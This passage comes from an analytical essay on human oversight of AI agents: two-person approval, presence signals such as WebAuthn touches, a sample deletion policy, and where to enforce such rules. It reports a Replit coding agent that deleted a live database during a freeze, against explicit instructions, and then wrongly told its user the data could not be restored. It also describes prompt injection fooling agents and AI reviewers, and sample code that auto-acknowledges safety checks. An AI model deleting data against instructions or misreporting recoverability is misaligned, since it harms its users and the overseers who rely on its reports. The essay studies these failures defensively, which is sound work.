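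Stripe's answer makes sense if the danger comes from the agent. An agent that has misread a customer's email or followed an injected instruction may request a refund its owner never wanted, and the owner can reject it. A one-person business couldn't follow a rule that required another person. AlpacaX's *Out-of-band approval*, a post about the vendor's own product, argues similarly for separating channels instead of people. One person can request an action from the command line and approve it in Slack, but the credential that triggered the hold can't release it.

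The argument fails if the user is the danger. Suppose a clerk tells an agent to refund £900 to her brother's card, then approves the refund. One person has made both decisions, and the agent adds no independent judgment unless it refuses. Stripe's guide doesn't bar the person who instructed the agent from reviewing its request. If the clerk is a designated reviewer at a larger company, she might be able to use an agent to make a refund that she couldn't make in her own name.

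A user who requests an action because she is mistaken or deceived will probably approve it for the same reason. For example, if a forged invoice persuaded her to ask for a payment, she will probably approve the payment because she still believes the invoice is real.

I think GitHub has the better default for any organization with more than one person. The service should trace the agent's request back to the human who made it, count that person and the agent as one party, and require approval from someone else. The user's own approval is still worth having as a check on the agent, but not as a check on the user.

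### What the second person needs to see

A second person who reads only the agent's description of an action has the same limited information as any other approver. VKTR, a trade publication, warns that an approval screen can mislead when the agent writes the request or breaks a risky action into reasonable-looking steps. In its example, someone approves a refund without realising that malicious content has corrupted the agent's earlier context.

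The reviewer should see the exact values that the service acting on the approval will use, such as the account number and the amount. The service or harness can take these directly from the payment form, so the agent cannot leave any out.

The argument against showing only the raw action is that all its details can be correct even when the action is a mistake. Ben can't tell from an account number whether anyone ordered the cleaning. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists "the proposed action only" as a mistake in approval design. It recommends also storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences, organized so that reviewers don't have to search through logs. Raw actions can also be hard to read, as with the script that paid 40 invoices.

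But an agent's reasoning can persuade as well as inform, as it did in the Magentic-UI study. Stripe's system lets software attach a justification to an agent's request, such as "Customer support request for Jenny Rosen". A deceived agent could supply an equally plausible justification.

The reviewer probably needs both the original records and the agent's explanation, in that order. Ben could first check whether the payment details match the original invoice, and only then open the agent's explanation. If Ana has worked with the agent for an hour and absorbed its account of the task, Ben is useful partly because he hasn't seen that account.

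### Whether another AI can be the second party

GitHub now lets administrators count an approval from its AI, Copilot, toward the number of approvals a project requires, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and Copilot's approval lapses when somebody adds new changes, just as a person's does.

The best argument for an AI reviewer is that it can stop more bad actions than a more accurate human reviewer if its errors are independent of the first person's. Suppose Ana misses 20% of bad actions and an AI reviewer misses 40%, twice as many as Ben does. If the AI's misses are independent of Ana's, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% get past both, compared with 12% for Ana and Ben when their errors overlap. An AI reviewer is also available at night, isn't affected by boredom, and won't approve a request just because the finance director did.

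There is some evidence that a separate model can catch what people let through. In Yan's simulation, users approved many of the unrequested actions that a model had referred to them for approval. OpenAI's monitor for Operator caught nearly all the prompt injections in its test.

An AI reviewer may not stay independent of the agent during an attack, because text that fools the agent may also fool the reviewer, especially if the two are versions of the same model. AWS therefore advises against letting a language model that has read the same untrusted content decide how risky a request is. It recommends basing the final decision on fixed rules, with a model's opinion as an optional input. An AI reviewer that sees only the payment details and the company's records, not the invoice or web page, would be harder to fool but would have less information.

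An AI reviewer is also a weak defence against an insider who controls its settings, even though it can't be frightened or bribed. An administrator who can rewrite its instructions or replace it with a more lenient model can effectively cast its vote, much as an AWS administrator could once have cast a colleague's vote.

Established practice mostly favours keeping a human involved. NIST's control refers to two authorized "individuals", and an organization would struggle to argue that a model is one. PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI defences, says audit agents may assist but a person should make the final decision. In aviation, EASA lists cross-checks among the problems to consider when fewer pilots fly with more automation. It says cockpit technology needs more development before anyone explores whether such flights are feasible.

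A reasonable compromise is to let an AI block an action but not supply the second approval. Its mistakes then cause delays instead of losses, and if an attacker fools it, the company is no worse off than it would be without the AI, as long as people don't become less careful because the AI is there. An organization that does let Copilot's approval count should check whether it also counts for code that Copilot's own agent wrote. If it does, a project that requires only one approval might accept code that no person has approved.

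### Few documented deployments

Few published products from 2025 and 2026 require two people for an agent's action. The clearest example is GitHub's rule that the person who asks Copilot for code can't be the person who approves it. The rule applies only to projects that require approvals, and Copilot's new ability to approve code could weaken it.

Stripe comes close to requiring a second person. By default, it requires approval when an agent uses its key to create a refund, payout or currency conversion, cancel a subscription, or initiate an outbound payment or transfer. But one reviewer is enough, and that person may be the agent's user. Administrators can also change or delete these default rules, though a business can limit this by requiring approval for rule changes.

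Other sources describe options or plans. AWS's guide to agent security includes approval by several reviewers as one possibility for financial transactions, deletions and external communications, but also accepts a single reviewer. AlpacaX says that it has committed to true two-person control but doesn't offer it yet. (EU law requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications, which is a different matter from supervising an agent.)

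All of these rules require a second person's approval, but none requires that person to watch while the agent works. None comes with figures on how many bad actions the second person stopped. Companies may have stricter internal rules that they don't publish, particularly banks, which have long required two people to release large payments.

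## How a system can tell that a person is present

Software that enforces a rule requiring one or two people to be present must infer their presence from indirect evidence, such as an active tab or a touch on a security key. Such evidence is called a presence signal, and different signals support different conclusions.

### Four claims about the person

For the electricity payment, the bank or the agent provider might want to know any of four things:

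1. A person is there.
2. It is the right person, in this case the woman who gave the agent the task.
3. She is attending to what the agent does.
4. She intends this action, which is to pay £143 to this supplier.

Presence, identity, attention and intent are separate claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. A user's eight-year-old can touch her security key. The user can unlock her laptop with her own fingerprint and then watch television. She can follow every step of the agent's work without having decided to pay. She can also intend a payment without being there, if she sets limits in advance and goes out.

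A co-presence requirement depends mainly on attention, because someone who isn't paying attention won't stop anything, while approval depends on intention. The best-developed technology was designed to check presence and identity. With some extra work it can also provide evidence of intention, but it can't show that someone is watching.

### What makes a signal strong

A signal is good evidence of presence if it is common when someone is there and rare when nobody is. The ratio of the two measures its strength:

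strength = P(signal | person present) ÷ P(signal | person absent)

Multiplying the earlier odds that she is there by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose there is an even chance that she is at her laptop. If the bank's tab is active 95% of the time when she is there and 60% of the time when she isn't, the ratio is about 1.6, and an active tab raises the chance from 50% to 61%. If a touch arrives on request 90% of the time when she is there and 1% of the time when she isn't, the ratio is 90 and the chance rises to almost 99%. (All these figures are illustrative.)

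By the same formula, input from a device the agent controls is weak evidence that a person is present. An agent filling in a form may produce clicks and keystrokes. If the bank's site counts them, it will record recent activity whether or not the woman is there, so the ratio is close to 1 and the chance stays near 50%. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the check.

The agent provider can tell whether a person is present more easily than the bank can, because its harness can identify and ignore the clicks it sent. (Codex must do something similar to detect a person at a locked Mac.) But the bank then has to trust the provider's report, which may be wrong if an attacker has compromised the computer it comes from.

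### Seven signals compared

The table orders the signals only roughly from weak evidence to strong, because a camera is the best of them for showing attention but worse than a phone confirmation for showing intention.

| Signal | A person is there | The right person | Attending | Intends this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open session | No | Only at sign-in | No | No |
| Active tab | Weak | No | Weak | No |
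| Recent mouse or keyboard input | Good, if the agent didn't produce it | No | Weak | No |
| Touch on a security key | Strong | Someone who has the key | For a moment | Weak |
| Fingerprint or face check | Strong | Usually | For a moment | Weak |
| Separate device that displays the action | Strong | Usually, if it also checks who she is | To the request, at least briefly | Best available |
| Camera or gaze monitoring | Strong | Only if it recognises faces | Best available | No |

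An open session shows only that someone signed in earlier. It can last for minutes or weeks, depending on the service. An agent working in the user's browser uses the same session, so it can still be signed in while the user is asleep.

An active tab, which watch mode in Atlas relied on, shows that the page is at the front of a browser window. The signal lasts until someone changes tabs, so it can continue for hours after the person has left. It can also miss a person who is present, if they have two windows side by side and are watching the one that the browser doesn't count as active.

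Recent input is better because it goes stale by itself, but the designer has to decide how soon. If the person leaves just after moving the mouse, then:

unattended actions = how long the signal stays valid ÷ time per action

With a thirty-second inactivity limit, an agent that acts every two seconds can take 15 actions with nobody there. A script that makes a payment every half second can make 60. A shorter limit reduces these numbers but pauses the agent more often while people are reading carefully.

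A touch on a security key shows that someone was within reach of it at that moment. Touches could show continuing presence only if the agent kept asking for them. If it asked every five minutes and the user left at a random time, it would run unattended for two and a half minutes on average, which is 75 actions at one action every two seconds. Asking every ten seconds would cut that average to five seconds, but few people would put up with so many requests.

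A fingerprint or face check adds evidence of who is there, but it goes out of date as quickly as a touch. A fingerprint check can accept another household member who has enrolled a finger, or reject the right person because her hands are wet.

A confirmation on a separate device should be valid for one action only. Its main weakness is that she may press "approve" without reading.

Camera monitoring is the only signal here that can follow attention continuously. But a gaze tracker measures where a person's eyes point, and they can look straight at a wrong account number while thinking about something else. Glasses or poor light can also make the system lose track of someone who is watching closely.

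### User presence and user verification in WebAuthn

The most precise definitions come from WebAuthn, the standard that lets people sign in to websites with passkeys and security keys. An authenticator, such as a security key, a phone or part of a laptop, holds a secret key that works for only one website or a small group of related ones. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the latest version of the standard, distinguishes two tests the authenticator can run.

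In a test of user presence, someone interacts with the authenticator, usually by touching it, and the result is yes or no. User verification requires something more, such as a PIN, a password or a fingerprint, and is meant to distinguish one user from another.

If the bank asks for a signature, the process has five steps:

1. The bank sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the address of the site that is asking. It sends the authenticator a hash of the result, a short code that changes if any of the data changes.
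3. The woman touches the authenticator, or also enters her PIN or uses her fingerprint.
4. The authenticator signs the hash together with its own data, which includes one bit for user presence and another for user verification.
5. The bank checks the signature, the challenge, the site's address and the presence bit. If it required verification, it checks that bit too.

The challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old signature, but it doesn't show exactly when someone touched the key. The standard's sample code allows five minutes for a response. A bank that used the same limit would know that someone touched the key during those five minutes, but not whether that person was still there when it sent the payment.

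A bank that needs to know who is present must set verification to "required", because with "preferred" it can receive a valid signature after only a touch. Authenticating with a passkey always requires a presence test, but a browser can sometimes create a passkey without a new test if the user has already consented. A newly created passkey is therefore poor evidence that anyone is at the computer.

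Verification is also weaker evidence of identity than it sounds, because it shows only that the user is the same one as before, without giving the bank a name. W3C treats everyone who shares an authenticator as the same user. If the woman's partner has enrolled his fingerprint on the laptop or knows the PIN, the bank can't tell the two of them apart.

W3C encourages websites to let each user register several credentials in case one is lost, so two valid signatures could come from the same person. To enforce dual authorization, a bank therefore has to establish at enrolment that the two credentials belong to different people. Even then, it relies on those people not to share their keys and PINs.

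### Why neither test shows that she read the payment

W3C defines user consent as agreement with what the user is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. An authenticator can detect only a gesture, which the standard describes as "often employed to indicate user consent", and not whether the user read or understood the prompt.

By default, the signature doesn't cover the payment details either. The browser's data has standard fields for the challenge and the site's address, but none for the payee or the amount. The bank can keep a record of which payment it sent the challenge for, but that record doesn't show what was on her screen when she touched the key.

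Many security keys have no screen, so the browser displays the prompt. If the agent controls the computer, the user is relying on that computer to show them what they are approving. They might touch the key thinking they are signing in when the request is for a payment.

A person's response time is a small clue to whether they checked the request. Someone who responds in 0.4 seconds hasn't compared two account numbers. But a slow response may only mean that the person was looking for their key, and in Yan's simulation, the group that took longer over each prompt was no better at blocking overreach.

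The system would get better evidence by asking her for something that appears only in the payment details, such as the last four digits of the payee's account number. She has to find the number to answer, though if it is wrong, she may still not know. Doing this for every payment would be tedious, so it makes most sense for new payees.

### Confirming on a separate device

A separate confirmation surface is a screen that the agent can't change or operate, such as the bank's app on the woman's phone. Because the agent can't press the button there, an approval is much better evidence that a person was present. The app can also show the payee and amount as the bank received them, even if the agent's summary on the laptop left something out.

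The phone has to show the action itself. A message that asks "Approve request from your laptop?" gives her nothing to check.

The device also has to be separate in practice. Under WebAuthn, a website can ask for a phone or a security key, but the browser can ignore the request. Many passkeys also sync between devices, so the passkey on a user's phone may be on their laptop too. A bank that wants a separate device should register a specific one whose credential can't be copied, and accept only that credential for payments. The authenticator's signed data includes a flag showing whether the credential can be copied, but the bank has to trust the authenticator to set it correctly.

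*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a more detailed version for agents that push code and publish software packages. A developer first signs a mandate that lists the services the agent can use, the actions it can take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Routine actions need only the mandate. When the agent tries to take an action that needs fresh approval, such as publishing a package, a separate program that holds the agent's keys sends a summary of the action to the developer's own device.

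The developer approves with a passkey, which signs a hash of a record containing the exact action, the service's address and a fresh challenge from the service. If anyone changes the action afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the service refuses the action. The fresh challenge prevents anyone from reusing the approval for an identical action later.

Ganesan replaces WebAuthn's presence and verification bits with one that means the agent is acting within its mandate and another that means a human approved this specific action. A service can then tell whether a developer has just agreed to publish this package or only gave the agent general permission to publish packages last month.

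Ganesan hasn't fully implemented the design and argues informally that it is secure. The threat model excludes attackers with administrator privileges on the developer's machine. If the design works as described, it would provide good evidence that the developer approved a specific action, but not that the developer understood the summary. It also wouldn't show that anyone was watching the agent, since the developer could approve the action from elsewhere.

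### New work on proof of human involvement

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, writes in *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* that there is "no consistent way to verify user intent" when agents act for people, because existing systems assume direct human interaction. For example, a bank that receives a completed form in a valid session has no standard way to tell whether the customer or her agent filled it in.

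In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on authentication for agents and work on payments that draws on contributions from Google and Mastercard. OpenAI has joined the alliance, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI joins FIDO Alliance to help AI agent authentication push* (2026).

Part of the authentication group's job is to clearly distinguish actions that a user initiates from those that an agent initiates. If services adopted a reliable way to label them, the bank would no longer have to guess from mouse movements. The alliance is also working on "Verifiable User Instructions", which would let users authorize agents through phishing-resistant methods, so that the agents perform only approved actions. These instructions would be evidence of the user's intention, but she could still give them and leave, so a service that required her to watch would need another signal.

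*A-Tag* (2026) describes a digital signature meant to show that a human was involved without revealing who. Software can produce a valid signature on a file with nobody there, so in this design a device first checks that a live person is present, and then a secure chip signs a hash of the file. A website could use this to check whether a person triggered an anonymous submission. The bank would also need to know who the person was, because anyone in the house could pass the test. A live person can also sign a file without reading it.

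### Privacy, accessibility and exclusion

Stronger evidence that a person is present usually requires the user to reveal more or do more. WebAuthn limits what she reveals by having the authenticator check her fingerprint locally and send the website only the result. But W3C notes that if the authenticator is built into the computer, the computer may also have access to the biometric data. This matters more when an agent is running on the same computer.

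Checking that an authenticator is genuine can also make its owner less anonymous. A manufacturer can build devices that produce an attestation, a signed statement about the device's make and capabilities, which helps a bank judge whether to trust the presence bit. W3C warns that attestation certificates can be used to track people or link their accounts, although there are ways to reduce this risk.

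Camera monitoring is much more intrusive, because it may film a user's home and other people who never agreed to it. Even a log of mouse activity can become a minute-by-minute record of an employee's working day. A provider can reduce the intrusion by processing the signal on the user's device, sending out only "present" or "absent", and deleting the rest. Even with these protections, continuous video seems out of proportion for paying a £143 electricity bill. Confirming the payee and amount on a phone is much less intrusive and gives better evidence that the user wants to pay.

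Some signals would wrongly classify disabled people as absent. A blind user listening to a screen reader may go for a while without pressing a key, and a gaze tracker can't show whether he is paying attention. Someone who controls the computer by voice may produce clicks through software, so a check that ignores all software-generated input would ignore her clicks along with the agent's.

W3C says that authenticators that can verify a user should offer more than one method, such as a fingerprint and a PIN. It also says that timed steps should follow web accessibility guidelines on giving people enough time, and it lets browsers adjust a website's time limit. An agent provider could apply the same principles to a presence rule by letting users choose between signals and extend the idle limit. However, a longer limit also lets the agent run for longer after the user leaves.

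Requiring a separate device excludes people who don't have one, or who share one with their family. A user who loses her only authenticator may also lose access to her account. W3C's remedy is to register several authenticators, which is easy for someone who already owns a phone and a laptop, but others may have to buy a second security key.

Checking for a specific person can shut out legitimate helpers. Suppose a man's daughter manages his bills because he can't. If the bank accepts only his fingerprint, she can't help when he is elsewhere. The family may then share his PIN, and the bank can no longer tell which of them is using the account. The bank would do better to register the daughter as an authorized person with her own credential.

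Agents could be especially useful to people who find websites hard to use, but requiring those people to watch the screen takes away much of that benefit. Someone who uses an agent because he can't see the bank's page isn't protected by a requirement to look at it. He would have a better chance of stopping a wrong payment if his phone read out the payee and amount, then waited for his answer.

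## Writing and enforcing the rule at a service

Suppose a mail-order company has an agent that deletes customers' records at their request. A wrong deletion is hard to reverse and harms someone outside the company, so the company requires somebody to watch. Software can't check this rule until the company specifies who counts as a watcher, what evidence to accept that they are watching, and what happens when that evidence stops arriving.

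### A sample policy

The policy below runs on a service that sits in front of the customer database. The agent can ask this service to delete a record, but it has no password for the database itself.

```
POLICY: delete customer records

TRIGGER     An agent asks to delete a record in the live database,
            or to overwrite one so that nothing useful remains.

WATCHER     A member of the records team who did not give
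            the agent this task.

START       The watcher approves the exact list of records
            on their own phone, with a fingerprint or PIN.

SIGNAL      A key press, tap or scroll on the watching screen.
            Input from the agent does not count.
MAX AGE     30 seconds
HOLD        30 seconds for each record

FOR EACH record on the approved list:
    show the whole record to the watcher
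    wait for the HOLD to end, or for Skip or Stop
    IF the watcher pressed Stop        -> cancel the rest of the list
    IF the watcher pressed Skip        -> keep the record, go to the next
    IF the record changed since START  -> keep the record, go to the next
    IF the last SIGNAL is older than MAX AGE  -> LAPSE
    delete the record and write a LOG entry

LAPSE       Delete nothing and keep the place in the list.
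            If the watcher returns within 15 minutes,
            show the same record again for a full HOLD.
            Otherwise cancel the rest of the list.

NO WATCHER  After 2 hours without a START, ask the deputy.
            After 24 hours, cancel the request.

EMERGENCY   The duty manager can hide records without a watcher.
            Deleting them still needs one.

LOG         Record number, requester, agent, watcher, time of approval,
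            age of the last signal, result, and any skip, lapse,
            cancellation or emergency.
```

The hold and the maximum age of the signal are both 30 seconds so that, if the watcher leaves, the service can delete only the record that was already on the screen. If a signal stayed valid for two minutes, someone who left just after scrolling could miss up to four deletions, including three of records they had never seen.

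The policy requires approval as well as presence because the two screens show different information. The phone shows a list short enough to approve, while the watching screen shows each record in full, including details that wouldn't fit in the list, such as an unpaid refund.

At this pace, the watcher needs six minutes for twelve records but would need more than three hours for 400, and would probably stop reading before the end. For a job that size, the company would do better to make deletions reversible for a month and check a sample.

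The emergency exception covers cases such as the company accidentally publishing its customers' addresses. Staff then need to take the records offline within minutes, and hiding them is enough. If the exception also allowed permanent deletion, staff could easily start using it routinely to avoid finding a watcher.

The log identifies each customer by record number only. If it kept names and addresses, the company would still be storing the information it had promised to delete.

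### Three runs of the policy

At 10:00 on Tuesday, Maya in customer service asks the agent to handle 12 deletion requests. The agent finds the records and sends the list to the service. Maya can't be the watcher because she set the task, so the service notifies Tom on the records team. He approves the list on his phone at 10:05:00, and the first record appears on his screen. The service deletes it at 10:05:30.

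Ten seconds into the eighth record, Tom notices that the company still owes the customer a refund and presses Skip. The run ends at 10:10:40 with 11 records deleted and one left for Maya to look into.

Suppose Tom last scrolls at 10:06:50, then turns away to take a call. The service deletes the fourth record at 10:07:00, when his signal is ten seconds old. The fifth record appears, but by 10:07:30 his signal is 40 seconds old, so the service keeps the record and pauses. If he returns at 10:12, he gets a fresh 30 seconds to look at it. If he hasn't returned by 10:22:30, the service cancels the rest of the list, leaving four records deleted and eight untouched.

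The agent needs to receive that result, or it may tell Maya the job is finished. OpenAI advises developers to report what did and did not run before asking the model to continue.

The third run has no watcher because Tom is ill, so nobody approves the list. Shortly after noon, the service sends the request to his deputy, who is travelling. On Wednesday morning it cancels the request without deleting anything and notifies Maya. This is inconvenient, particularly if the company has promised customers a deadline.

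The service, not the agent's process, should wait for the reviewer. AWS says that on its platform for hosting agents, code that blocks while waiting for a reviewer can stop the agent from answering routine health checks. The platform ends the session if those checks go unanswered for 15 minutes.

### Risk tiers and fixed rules

The company can't have Tom watch everything the agent does, so it has to sort actions by risk. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides them into three tiers by impact and reversibility:

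- Autonomous: low-risk, reversible actions, which the agent takes alone.
- Notify: medium-risk actions, which go ahead while an operator is kept informed.
- Approve: high-risk or irreversible actions, which wait for a person's explicit approval.

AWS's page on approving critical decisions instead requires approval for everything except reading. Even a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The agent could correct a misspelled street name on its own under the three-tier scheme, but would have to wait for a reviewer under AWS's. The three-tier scheme seems better for small corrections, because frequent trivial requests encourage people to approve without reading. Neither scheme has a tier that requires someone to watch, so the sample policy would be an addition to both.

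A service should use fixed rules to make the final decision on an action's tier, for the reason AWS gives against relying on a model that has read untrusted text. If a rule puts every deletion in the top tier, a customer can't lower the tier by writing that deleting 300 accounts is routine cleaning.

A fixed rule can depend on circumstances as well as the type of action. AWS suggests using the frequency, time of day and origin of requests, along with any recent anomalies. For example, a company could require a second reviewer if an agent that normally asks for a dozen deletions in the morning asks for 300 at 3 a.m.

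Fixed rules don't cover actions their author forgot to include. A rule that is triggered only by the command "delete" won't apply when an agent replaces every field in a record with a blank, so the sample trigger also covers overwriting.

A reviewer can reduce repeated requests by approving a pattern once and letting later actions that match it go ahead. AWS advises that each grant should be revocable and limited to a specific command, type of input or resource. Permission to delete records in a test database might be reasonable, but AWS advises against grants as broad as permission to delete any record, which would remove human oversight from deletion.

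AWS recommends giving reviewers a time limit to respond. If it passes, the request should go to someone else, and if that person doesn't respond either, the system should fall back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. AWS also recommends logging who reviewed each action, when they received the request, when they answered and what they decided. These times can reveal approval fatigue. If a reviewer used to take 90 seconds to approve a list of 12 records and now takes four seconds, they have probably stopped reading it.

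### Three places to enforce the rule

The company can put its rule in the model's instructions, in the agent provider's software or at the service that holds the records.

The easiest way to write the rule is as an instruction in the text the model reads before each task, such as "never delete a customer record unless a colleague is watching." The model may follow the instruction nearly every time, but nothing blocks the deletion when it doesn't.

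In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin's posts, this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

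When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, and he was able to recover it himself. Whatever caused the deletion, the agent still had access to the live database, so the freeze worked only if the agent followed it.

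Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Fortune reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. The separation is the clearest example of enforcement, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

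OpenAI now tells developers that instructions complement application and runtime controls but don't replace them, and that a model's request to act "is not user permission".

The agent provider's software can hold an action until some condition is met. OpenAI says an approval policy determines when its coding agent, Codex, must stop and ask, while a separate sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits what Codex can technically do. The provider's software is also the easiest place to detect whether a person is present and to pause between steps.

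However, a provider's monitoring may act too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if the agent may be misreading its instructions. The review runs alongside the agent, so an action may already be complete when the system flags a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. For some types of request, the system can only send an alert. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions.

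Even a time limit may not stop an agent. In OpenAI's sample code for running a model's scripts, the program that sends a script waits 30 seconds for an answer. OpenAI warns that this limits only the wait, and that the environment running the script has to stop code that runs too long. If the wrong program enforces a presence rule, it could similarly report a pause while the script keeps deleting records.

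The provider's software also controls only the agents that run through it. If Maya's colleague uses a different company's agent with the same database login, the first provider's rule doesn't apply.

A rule at the relying service covers every agent that uses it. In AWS's version, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against written policies before the agent can act. This works only if every route to the records passes through the gateway. An agent could bypass it with an administrator's password left by mistake in a file the agent can read.

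The relying service has less information than the provider, though. The request it receives to delete record 5,182 doesn't show what Maya asked for or whether Tom is at his screen. The company should therefore enforce the rule at the database service and use the agent provider's software to supply evidence of the task and the person watching. It is still worth including the rule in the model's instructions, so that the agent wastes less time on requests the service would refuse.

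### The safety checks in the computer-use API

OpenAI did offer developers a check that resembled watch mode. It was part of the preview version of the computer-use API, the interface through which a developer's program sends screenshots to the model and receives actions to carry out. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, a guide to the same model on Microsoft's cloud, explains the check in detail:

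1. The developer's program sends a screenshot and, if the developer chooses, the address of the current page.
2. The API looks for malicious instructions in the screenshot, an address that seems irrelevant to the task, and an address on a sensitive domain.
3. If it finds any of these, it attaches a "pending safety check" to the next action the model proposes. The check has an ID, a code such as `sensitive_domain`, and a message.
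4. The program is meant to hand the decision to the end user.
5. After carrying out the action, the program returns a new screenshot and lists the check as acknowledged.

If a safety check has not been acknowledged, the API returns an error instead of continuing. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer who kept getting this error asked how to make the model ignore the check.

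Microsoft says that when a flag is for malicious instructions or an irrelevant address, the user should review the action and confirm that the model is behaving as intended. When the flag is for a sensitive domain, the developer should ensure that an end user is "actively monitoring the model actions". Microsoft calls this "watch mode" and leaves the implementation to the developer, suggesting only that they collect data on how the user engages with the site.

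The API can't verify any of this. It can check that the acknowledgement contains the right ID, but the developer's program supplies that ID and can do so with nobody in the room. The acknowledgement doesn't identify a person or show when they responded or whether they stayed. Microsoft (2025) wrote that these warnings "require human acknowledgment", but this is guidance for developers that the API can't enforce.

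The API also can't prevent a flagged click, because the developer's program sends the acknowledgement with the screenshot taken after the action. The API can only stop the task from continuing. Only the developer's program can prevent the click, by waiting for the user before it clicks. The sensitive-domain check also needs the page's address, so it isn't triggered if the program doesn't send one.

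Sample code matters because developers copy it. Microsoft's sample prints the warning and asks the person at the keyboard to type "y" or "n". This is a reasonable way to get approval, but the sample handles a sensitive-domain warning like any other, so the person can type "y" and leave. The sample also brings the browser page to the front before each action. If a developer treated an active tab as evidence that someone was present, the program would keep passing that check by itself.

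Other samples continue without human approval. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from a company that hosts browsers for agents, includes a starter program that acknowledges every check automatically. Steel tells developers to replace this with human approval in production. In Google's guide to its own computer-use tool, Gemini can mark an action as requiring confirmation, but the sample function meant to ask the user prints the explanation and immediately returns "CONTINUE". Unless the developer replaces that line, the program will approve every flagged action.

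Microsoft also offers human review in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Microsoft says the reviewer gets an email with a conversation ID, looks up the run and examines the pending action. The reviewer can be someone other than the user but sees the run only after it has paused. Microsoft warns that its safety checks can miss actions or trigger a review when there is no safety concern.

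In its current guide, OpenAI no longer tells developers to make sure someone is monitoring the agent, and it doesn't mention the sensitive-domain flag. It mentions pending safety checks only briefly. The guide's sample program stops when it encounters these checks, and OpenAI tells developers to add a human approval step only when their application can handle them. The guide recommends confirming consequential actions, restricting the agent to a list of allowed sites and actions, and supporting cancellation. A developer who wants a co-presence requirement now has to build all of it.

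### Binding an approval to the exact action

Suppose a program asks Tom to approve a click on a button that deletes a test record. The program specifies the click as a pair of coordinates, such as 405 pixels across and 157 down. While Tom is deciding, a banner loads at the top of the page and pushes everything down. A different button, which deletes a real customer's record, is now at those coordinates. Tom approves the click on the test record, and the program deletes the customer's record instead.

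OpenAI's sample program deals with this by checking each click twice. The task is to open the pickup details for a fictional parcel. When the model proposes a click, the program finds the "Show pickup details" control and allows the click only if it falls inside that control. Immediately before clicking, the program finds the control again and stops with an error if the click would now miss. The second check is there because the page may have changed after approval, according to a comment in the code.

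(The approval in this sample comes from a function the developer wrote, but the same problem arises when a person approves. It is probably worse then, because people take longer to answer.)

The second check confirms where the click will land but not what it will do. If the website changed what opening the pickup details does, the control would still be in the same place and the program would still click it. Another of OpenAI's samples also checks what the agent types. It allows only the name "Mira", and only in the name field of a visitor badge form.

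The relying service can make a stronger check, because it knows what it is about to do. When Tom approves a deletion, the service stores a hash of its details. Before deleting, it tests whether:

hash(action about to run) = hash(action approved)

For each record on Tom's list, the hash should cover the database name, the record number and a version number that goes up with every edit. If the agent adds a thirteenth record, that record has no matching approval. If a customer on the list places an order at 10:06, her record's version number changes, so the service keeps the record. Hashing each record separately means her order doesn't cancel the other 11 deletions.

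An approval should also expire and work only once. If the agent resends an approved request for a £900 refund, the customer could be refunded twice, although deleting the same record twice does no further harm.

A good binding still can't correct a bad approval. If Tom approved the wrong customer, the service will delete exactly that customer's record.

### What a relying service can learn about the person

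The mail-order company controls both its agent and its database. A shop or bank usually receives requests from agents that other companies run, so it has to rely on whatever evidence comes with each request.

| Evidence | What it proves to the service | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent request | It came from a particular provider's agent | Who the user is, what they asked for, and whether anyone is watching |
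| Step-up authentication | Someone who could pass the check did so just now | Whether they knew what the agent was about to do |
| Approval on a separate device | Someone approved this action, if the device displays and signs its details | Whether they understood it, and whether they stayed |
| AP2, human present | The user, or a provider vouching for her, approved this exact purchase | Whether she watched the agent choose it |
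| AP2, human not present | The purchase fits limits approved earlier | Whether she would want this particular purchase |

An AI agent's provider can sign parts of each request with a secret key, and the website can check the signature with a public one. The AI Agent Index records that ChatGPT agent signed every request it sent and named chatgpt.com as the signer. Without the signature, a website might have mistaken the agent for a person, because its requests could describe the browser as an ordinary version of Chrome.

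A bank could use these signatures to apply stricter rules to agents. But it couldn't assume that every unsigned request comes from a person, because an agent whose provider doesn't sign its requests may look just like the account holder.

Step-up authentication means asking a signed-in user for fresh proof of identity before a riskier action. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of the problem this addresses. A user tells her agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. It can do this because its access token, a digital pass she may have approved weeks earlier, still permits purchases, and the shop can see that the token is valid but can't see her instruction.

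If the shop had asked for a fingerprint at checkout, the user would have had a chance to refuse. Payment companies already have the means to do this. PayPal, for example, lists device keys, biometrics and "adaptive step-ups" among its ways of verifying consent. But the check works only if the agent can't complete it. If the shop emails a six-digit code and the agent can read the user's inbox, the agent can enter the code itself.

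The sample policy uses approval on a separate device only to start the run, because Tom could approve the list from a train and then put his phone away.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

AP2, a payment specification introduced by Google, turns a user's approval into signed records that shops and payment companies can check. It treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the user must give approval on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model.

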